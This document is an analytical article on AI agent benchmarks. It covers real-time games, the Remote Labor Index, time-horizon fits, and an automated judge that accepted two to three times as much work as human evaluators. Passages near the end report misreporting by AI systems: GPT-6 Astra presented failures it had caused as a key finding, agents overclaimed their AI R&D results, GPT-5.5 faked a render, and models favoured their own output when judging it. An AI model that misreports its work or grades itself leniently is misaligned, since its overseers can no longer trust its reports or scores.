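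Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol, using a scaffold that allowed one action per response, won 60.8% of attempts at turn-based games but only 16.7% at games in which a player who does nothing gets hurt or loses.

Other studies have isolated the effect of time by running the same tasks with and without a pause while the model thinks. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) used 100 small games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 games and 30 websites with changing content, such as live auctions.

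| Test | Model | Success with pauses | Success in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small games | GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 9% |
| 50 game and web tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 14% |
| 120 browser games, one action per response | GPT-6.1 Sol | 56% | 38% |
| The same 120 games, with programs allowed | GPT-6.1 Sol | 73% | 69% |

The first three rows show that models often choose the right action too late. Difficulty reading screenshots can't be the whole explanation. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models text descriptions of the game instead of screenshots. With the clock stopped, GPT-6.1 Sol beat a faster decision model called Jev in five of six types of game. In real time, GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response and averaged 1.51 points out of 100, against Jev's 13.51.

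Unlike the agents, people did better on the games than on the web tasks. In the study by Tang and colleagues, humans succeeded on 72.0% of attempts at the games, while the best agent managed 31.7%. On the web tasks, which came with detailed instructions, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and humans only 7.3%. Acting every 0.87 seconds on average helped people in the games, but they may have needed longer to absorb unfamiliar rules.

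### Letting a program play

The last row of the table is for AutoPILOT, a scaffold by Zhao and colleagues that avoids the delay by letting the model write a short program. The program reads the screen and acts about every 0.4 seconds without waiting for the model. In a space shooter, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a program that found the ship and the bullets by their colors and dodged while firing. After three losses, it won within a minute and a half of the start. Across the games with a penalty for inaction, the success rate rose from 16.7% to 62.5%.

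Fable 5 could have tried this on the RLI, since it ran in Claude Code and was free to write programs. CAIS doesn't say whether any agent did. How well the method works also depends on the model's skill. Aggarwal and Welleck found that permission to write code raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 9% to 31%, but the weaker GPT-6 Luna's only from 1% to 5%.

Later Claude models have mixed results. Fable 5.1 completed about 16% of the *Realtime-Bench* tasks, taking five to seven seconds per decision. Zhao and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 with AutoPILOT, and it did at least as well as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 68.6%. With a suitable scaffold, the best models of late 2026 can therefore play many real-time games.

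That doesn't yet make them playtesters. All these tests measure winning or progress, and none requires a bug report. A program written to dodge bullets may win the level without detecting that the score counter is wrong. Testers also need to do things that a good player avoids, such as walking into every wall to check whether they can pass through any of them.

### Human hours as a measure of difficulty

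CAIS mentions transcription and playtesting to explain a wider result: the time a professional needs says little about whether an AI will complete an RLI project. That conflicts with time-horizon analysis, a common way of summarizing what AI agents can do. It assumes that a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, and it describes the model by the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The usual formula is:

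chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b × (ln t − ln h)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as the logarithm of t rises. The formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b). For a model with a horizon of two hours and b = 1, it gives:

- half-hour task: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 80%
- two-hour task: 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%
- eight-hour task: 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

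CAIS grouped the RLI projects by how long the professional had taken and plotted each model's pass rate. Pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. CAIS concluded that the time-horizon model fits the data poorly and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

The time horizon is almost meaningless when success rate barely changes with job length. Suppose Fable 5 passes 15.8% of projects at the median length of 11.5 hours, and its success rate falls from about 19% on one-hour jobs to 13% on 100-hour jobs (b = 0.1). The formula then gives a time horizon of about two thousandths of a second. If the success rate instead rises from 13% to 19% over the same range (b = −0.1), the 50% point is about 24,000 years. The 38 accepted projects are too few to reliably tell these two cases apart.

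### How strong the evidence is

CAIS doesn't publish the number of projects or successes in each time band, but they must be small. Completion times exist for 84% of the projects, or about 202. If Fable 5 passed those at its usual rate, it had about 32 successes. Four equal bands would then each have roughly eight successes in 50 projects. The 95% interval for eight out of 50 runs from about 8% to 29%, so a gentle decline in the success rate across the bands could easily go unnoticed.

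A steep fall in success as jobs get longer would be easy to see. The model in the example above, with its two-hour horizon, would pass 40% of three-hour jobs but only 4% of 50-hour jobs, or 20 successes against two in bands of 50 projects. The RLI results are therefore good evidence that success doesn't fall sharply with length, but weak evidence that it rises.

The self-reported hours are also imprecise. When a professional gave a range, the benchmark's makers used the midpoint, and each time reflects how fast one freelancer works. Random errors like these put some long jobs in the short bands and some short jobs in the long ones, which makes any real decline in success on longer jobs look less steep.

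Still, jobs with more reported hours tended to cost more, so the hours are at least somewhat informative. Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of 0.785 between hours and price, both on logarithmic scales. The missing 16% of projects could change the overall pattern if they were unusually short and easy or long and hard, but CAIS gives no indication of either.

The longest jobs may still be harder. No agent in 2025 completed a project priced at several thousand dollars, and expensive projects usually take many hours. There are too few such projects to affect the overall trend much.

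CAIS accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in specific fields such as coding. This can be true even if the overall success rate doesn't change with length, because the mix of work may differ between short and long jobs. Suppose an agent passes 60% of short coding jobs, 30% of long ones and no music transcriptions. If the short jobs are half coding and half transcription, and the long jobs are all coding, the agent passes 30% of each group. A client guessing whether an agent can do a job should therefore compare its length only with that of similar jobs, because a two-hour transcription may well be harder for the agent than a two-day coding job.

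## Why people still had to judge the work

Judging one model's work on the Remote Labor Index takes people roughly 90 to 140 hours. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues collected two or three verdicts on each project, and each verdict took 11.4 minutes on average. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried to save this labor by building an automated judge, an AI agent that decides whether a client would accept a deliverable. When tested on two new models, this judge accepted two to three times as much work as people did.

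### The experiment

The judge opened the AI's files and the professional's files in real applications, inspected both as a client would, and decided whether the AI's work was acceptable. CAIS first calibrated it on four older systems that people had already judged: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had accepted 32 of these systems' 960 deliverables (3.3%). CAIS adjusted the judge's threshold, which was the same for every project and system, until the judge accepted about the same share.

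The judge had a threshold, so it presumably scored each deliverable and accepted those above a cutoff, but CAIS doesn't describe the score. CAIS then applied the judge, with the same threshold, to work by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which it hadn't used in the calibration. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Work by | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
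|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 32 of 960 (3.3%) | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 (6.25%) | 43 of 240 (17.9%) | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 (8.33%) | 45 of 240 (18.8%) | 2.3× |

People accepted only 15 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, so at least 28 of the judge's 43 acceptances for that model were wrong. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of the judge's 45 acceptances were wrong. If a client had paid for the work this judge accepted from either model, more than half of those deliverables would have been unacceptable.

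The judge was also more lenient with the new models' bad work. It passed at least 11–12% of the deliverables that people had rejected. It passed only about 30 of the older systems' deliverables in total, so it passed at most roughly 3% of the ones people had rejected.

In the report on Fable 5's score, CAIS calls the judge only "a frontier agent", so the judge wasn't necessarily Fable 5. The table has no automated score for Fable 5's work. Multiplying Fable 5's 15.8% by the two overestimates would give 36% to 46%, but this would be a guess because the overestimate varies from model to model.

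### Why a threshold set on poor work fails on better work

The calibration matched the number of acceptances, which is a weak test. A judge could be wrong about all 32 deliverables it accepted, and the total would still be right. CAIS doesn't report how often the judge and the human evaluators agreed on individual projects.

A judge can pass the calibration and then fail. Suppose it notices obvious faults, such as missing files, but can't tell acceptable work from work that looks good but has a hidden fault, and the threshold lets through half of everything that looks good. The numbers here are invented, except for the acceptance totals, which are close to the real ones.

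| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable work | 8 | 20 |
| Looks good but has a hidden fault | 8 | 70 |
| Has an obvious fault | 224 | 150 |
| **Total** | **240** | **240** |
| Looks good to the judge | 16 | 90 |
| Accepted by the judge | 8 | 45 |

On the older model's work, the automated judge wrongly rejects four acceptable deliverables and wrongly accepts four bad ones. These errors cancel out in the total number accepted, so the judge seems accurate. The newer model produces far more bad work that the judge accepts. The judge wrongly accepts 35 of its deliverables and wrongly rejects ten, so the total is 25 too high.

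A stricter threshold would not solve this. If the judge accepted only 20 of the newer model's 90 good-looking deliverables, the number accepted would be right, but only four or five of those 20 would be acceptable. The same threshold would make the older model look worse than it is. Choosing the threshold would also require human verdicts on the newer model, which the judge was supposed to replace.

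CAIS checked whether its choice of threshold caused the overestimates. Across the range of thresholds CAIS considered reasonable, the judge still overestimated GPT-5.5 by about three times and Opus 4.8 by about two and a half times.

An AI critic had also probably reviewed the newer models' work before it reached the judge, because CAIS introduced its worker-critic loop together with those models. The older systems seem to have had no such reviewer. A critic removes the faults that an AI can see, so if it misses the same faults as the judge, the judge will detect few faults in the finished work. Part of the overestimate may therefore come from the loop rather than from the models. Running the judge on work that Opus 4.8 produced without the critic would test this, but CAIS has not published such a run.

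### What the rank correlation shows

CAIS says the judge still ranked the models correctly, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90 between its scores and the human ones. This measure compares only the order of the models. Without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1, so 0.90 means the order was nearly right. CAIS doesn't say which models the figure covers. If it covers the six in the experiment, swapping two neighbors would give 0.94, and swapping two separate pairs of neighbors would give 0.89. A tie can produce values between those two.

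The errors would then have to be in the order of the four older systems, because the judge put both new models above the rest and in the right order. Those errors hardly matter because the older systems were close, with people accepting between six and ten projects from each. But the correct order of the new models isn't strong evidence that the judge is reliable either, because it separated them by only two projects, while people separated them by five.

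CAIS concludes that an automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress. The judge got the direction of progress right but exaggerated its size. From the average of the older systems to Opus 4.8, the human acceptance rate rose 2.5-fold, while the judge's rose about sixfold. The rank correlation doesn't reflect this exaggeration, because it would be just as high if the judge had accepted 200 of Opus 4.8's projects.

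### Whether poor software skills explain the errors

CAIS says the judge failed because the job is difficult. A judge has to open the files in the right professional programs, use those programs competently and assess the work as a client would. Operating software is one of the weakest skills of current agents, so the judge has the same limitations as the agents it judges. CAIS gives the example of a bathroom render that GPT-5.5 faked, which a judge can detect only by inspecting the 3D model.

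This explanation fits the bathroom well but the engagement ring less well. The ring's rounded prongs are visible without skill in 3D software. The difficulty is knowing that they are wrong for a pointed diamond, so an agent could open every file correctly and still accept the ring.

OpenAI's automated grader fell slightly short of human experts on GDPval, the company's test of AI on tasks from many professions. According to CAIS, the grader agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts agreement between the experts at 71%, which would put the grader at about 66%. GDPval's tasks include writing, web research and administrative work, which call for much less specialist software than the RLI, so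 the gap suggests that software skills aren't the only problem for automated graders.

The five-point gap in agreement is compatible with an overestimate of two to three times, because agreement counts matching verdicts and the overestimate compares totals. CAIS's judge nearly tripled GPT-5.5's score by giving at least 28 wrong verdicts on 240 projects, yet it could still have agreed with people on up to 88% of them. Because almost all the work was bad, a judge that rejected every project would have agreed with people on 94%.

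A test at Carnegie Mellon University gives more direct evidence that judging quality is hard in itself. According to Inc. Russia, nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems, and GPT-6 Astra checked each of the 135 resulting papers four times against strict criteria. Human scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Reading a research paper doesn't require a 3D modeling program, so poor software skills probably don't explain all of that disagreement.

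GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems it judged, and it gave itself the best result, with 11 papers free of violations compared with six for the runner-up. It may have deserved first place, but a model can be biased when it judges its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on research by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 models and found that more capable models were no less biased toward their own output, and that some were more biased.

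Such bias probably isn't the main reason for the RLI result. A judge might favor models from the company whose model it is built on, but CAIS's judge greatly overrated both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A general preference for AI work over human work could explain both errors, but CAIS did not test for it.

### Epoch AI's tests of newer models

In autumn 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested newer models than those in CAIS's experiment on work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model got its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee gets, but only one attempt per task and no human help.

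*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the points on a checklist of what Epoch expects from employees. Yet Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. A grader that adds up fulfilled requirements can therefore give a fairly high score to unacceptable work. The RLI's makers had the same difficulty with checklists, so they ask evaluators for one overall verdict.

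Some of the mistakes show how poorly a model can judge its own results. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

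*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes an Epoch experiment in which agents tried to invent a new method for training AI models. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human-designed method.

The November round included the still newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees. In research tasks they relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a serious problem for an automated judge on the RLI, whose task is to compare AI work with a professional's.

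Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but Epoch's human graders scored Fable 5.2 higher by 17 points on the real tasks.

Models are improving at some of this work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An automated judge might also be able to assess simple charts well before it can assess a 3D ring.

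### What this implies for the critic

The critic in the worker-critic loop does much the same job as the automated judge. CAIS has not published tests of the critic's accuracy, so readers have to infer its weaknesses from the judge's.

The critic may have had a harder task than the judge. The judge could compare the AI's files with the professional's, while CAIS describes the critic as checking the work only against the brief. If the judge passed more than a tenth of the bad work even with that comparison, the critic probably approved some bad work too. The loop stops once the critic approves the work, so a worker with money left in its budget may have submitted work it could still have improved.

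A lenient critic is still useful. If the critic wrongly accepts a deliverable, the worker only loses a chance to fix it, and human evaluators can still reject the result, whereas a wrong acceptance by the judge makes the score wrong. Even a critic that caught only missing files would save some projects without harming any.

Suppose 100 drafts each have one fault, which is obvious in 60 drafts and hidden in 40. The critic catches 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the hidden ones, and the worker repairs everything the critic catches. Six obvious faults and 36 hidden ones remain. The loop has repaired 58 drafts, but the hidden share of the remaining faults has risen from 40% to 86%. Human evaluators would then have to search harder for reasons to reject the work.

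More rounds of self-review don't necessarily help either. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) describes a test in which the startup TryAI had Fable 5 and three other models copy two famous paintings stroke by stroke. The models could compare their drawing with the original at any time. In all eight runs, the final drawing scored lower than an earlier version. Fable 5 checked its Mona Lisa 27 times, but its score barely changed after the fifth check.

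TryAI's models reviewed their own drawings, while CAIS used a separate critic to avoid overly optimistic self-reviews. TryAI's score also measured similarity to the original painting, and a drawing can become less similar without looking worse. TryAI's result is still a reason to keep earlier drafts. CAIS doesn't say whether its workers could return to an earlier version or had to submit the last one.

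### How reliable the human verdicts are

People make mistakes too, and the published evidence on the RLI's evaluators dates from 2025. According to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025), a panel of 40 people judged the first round. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as trained workers and subject experts. The benchmark's makers revised the instructions and checked the evaluators' work until they agreed at least 85% of the time on a random subset of projects. With the final instructions, agreement reached 94.4%.

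The 94.4% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because evaluators rejected nearly everything. They accepted only 25 of the 1,440 deliverables that the six agents of 2025 produced, or 1.7%. If the 94.4% counts pairs of verdicts and the subset was typical, evaluators disagreed 5.6% of the time, more than three times the acceptance rate. They clearly agreed about bad work, but how well they agreed about good work is much less certain.

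Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations. CAIS's July 2026 report gives no newer figures for agreement or evaluation time. GDPval may indicate what to expect, because its AI work was already close to human quality on many tasks and its experts reportedly agreed only 71% of the time.

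A majority vote removes many individual errors. If each evaluator has the same chance e of giving the wrong verdict, and the errors are independent, then:

- agreement between two evaluators = 1 − 2e(1 − e)
- chance that the majority of three is wrong = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

| Agreement | Errors by one evaluator | Errors by the majority | Wrong verdicts in 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% | fewer than 1 |
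| 80% | 11.3% | 3.5% | about 8 |
| 71% | 17.6% | 8.2% | about 20 |

In practice the evaluators' errors are not independent. If one evaluator misses a hidden fault, the others are likely to miss it too, so the majority will be wrong more often than the table suggests.

Random errors would also tend to raise the score, because there is much more bad work to accept by mistake than good work to reject. Suppose a model deserves 38 acceptances and the evaluators' majority vote is wrong 3.5% of the time. They would wrongly accept about seven of the other 202 deliverables and wrongly reject about one of the 38. The model would get 44 acceptances, or 18.3% instead of 15.8%.

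Rechecking every acceptance, as the makers did in 2025, would remove most of that excess, but there are more acceptances to recheck as models succeed more often. The six agents in the first round had 25 acceptances in total, while Fable 5.2 alone had 99.

The opposite mistake, rejecting acceptable work, is harder to rule out. The index's makers checked 50 comparisons in 2025 and found no such mistakes, which put the upper limit on the error rate at 5.8%. At that rate, a sample of 50 would contain no mistakes about one time in 20 (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

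That limit applies to work from 2025, much of which had such obvious faults that a wrongful rejection was unlikely. Fable 5's rejected work probably includes many more borderline cases, so its rate of wrongful rejections could be higher. Even at a rate of 5.8%, about 12 of its 202 rejected deliverables would have been good enough, and counting them would raise its score to about 21%.
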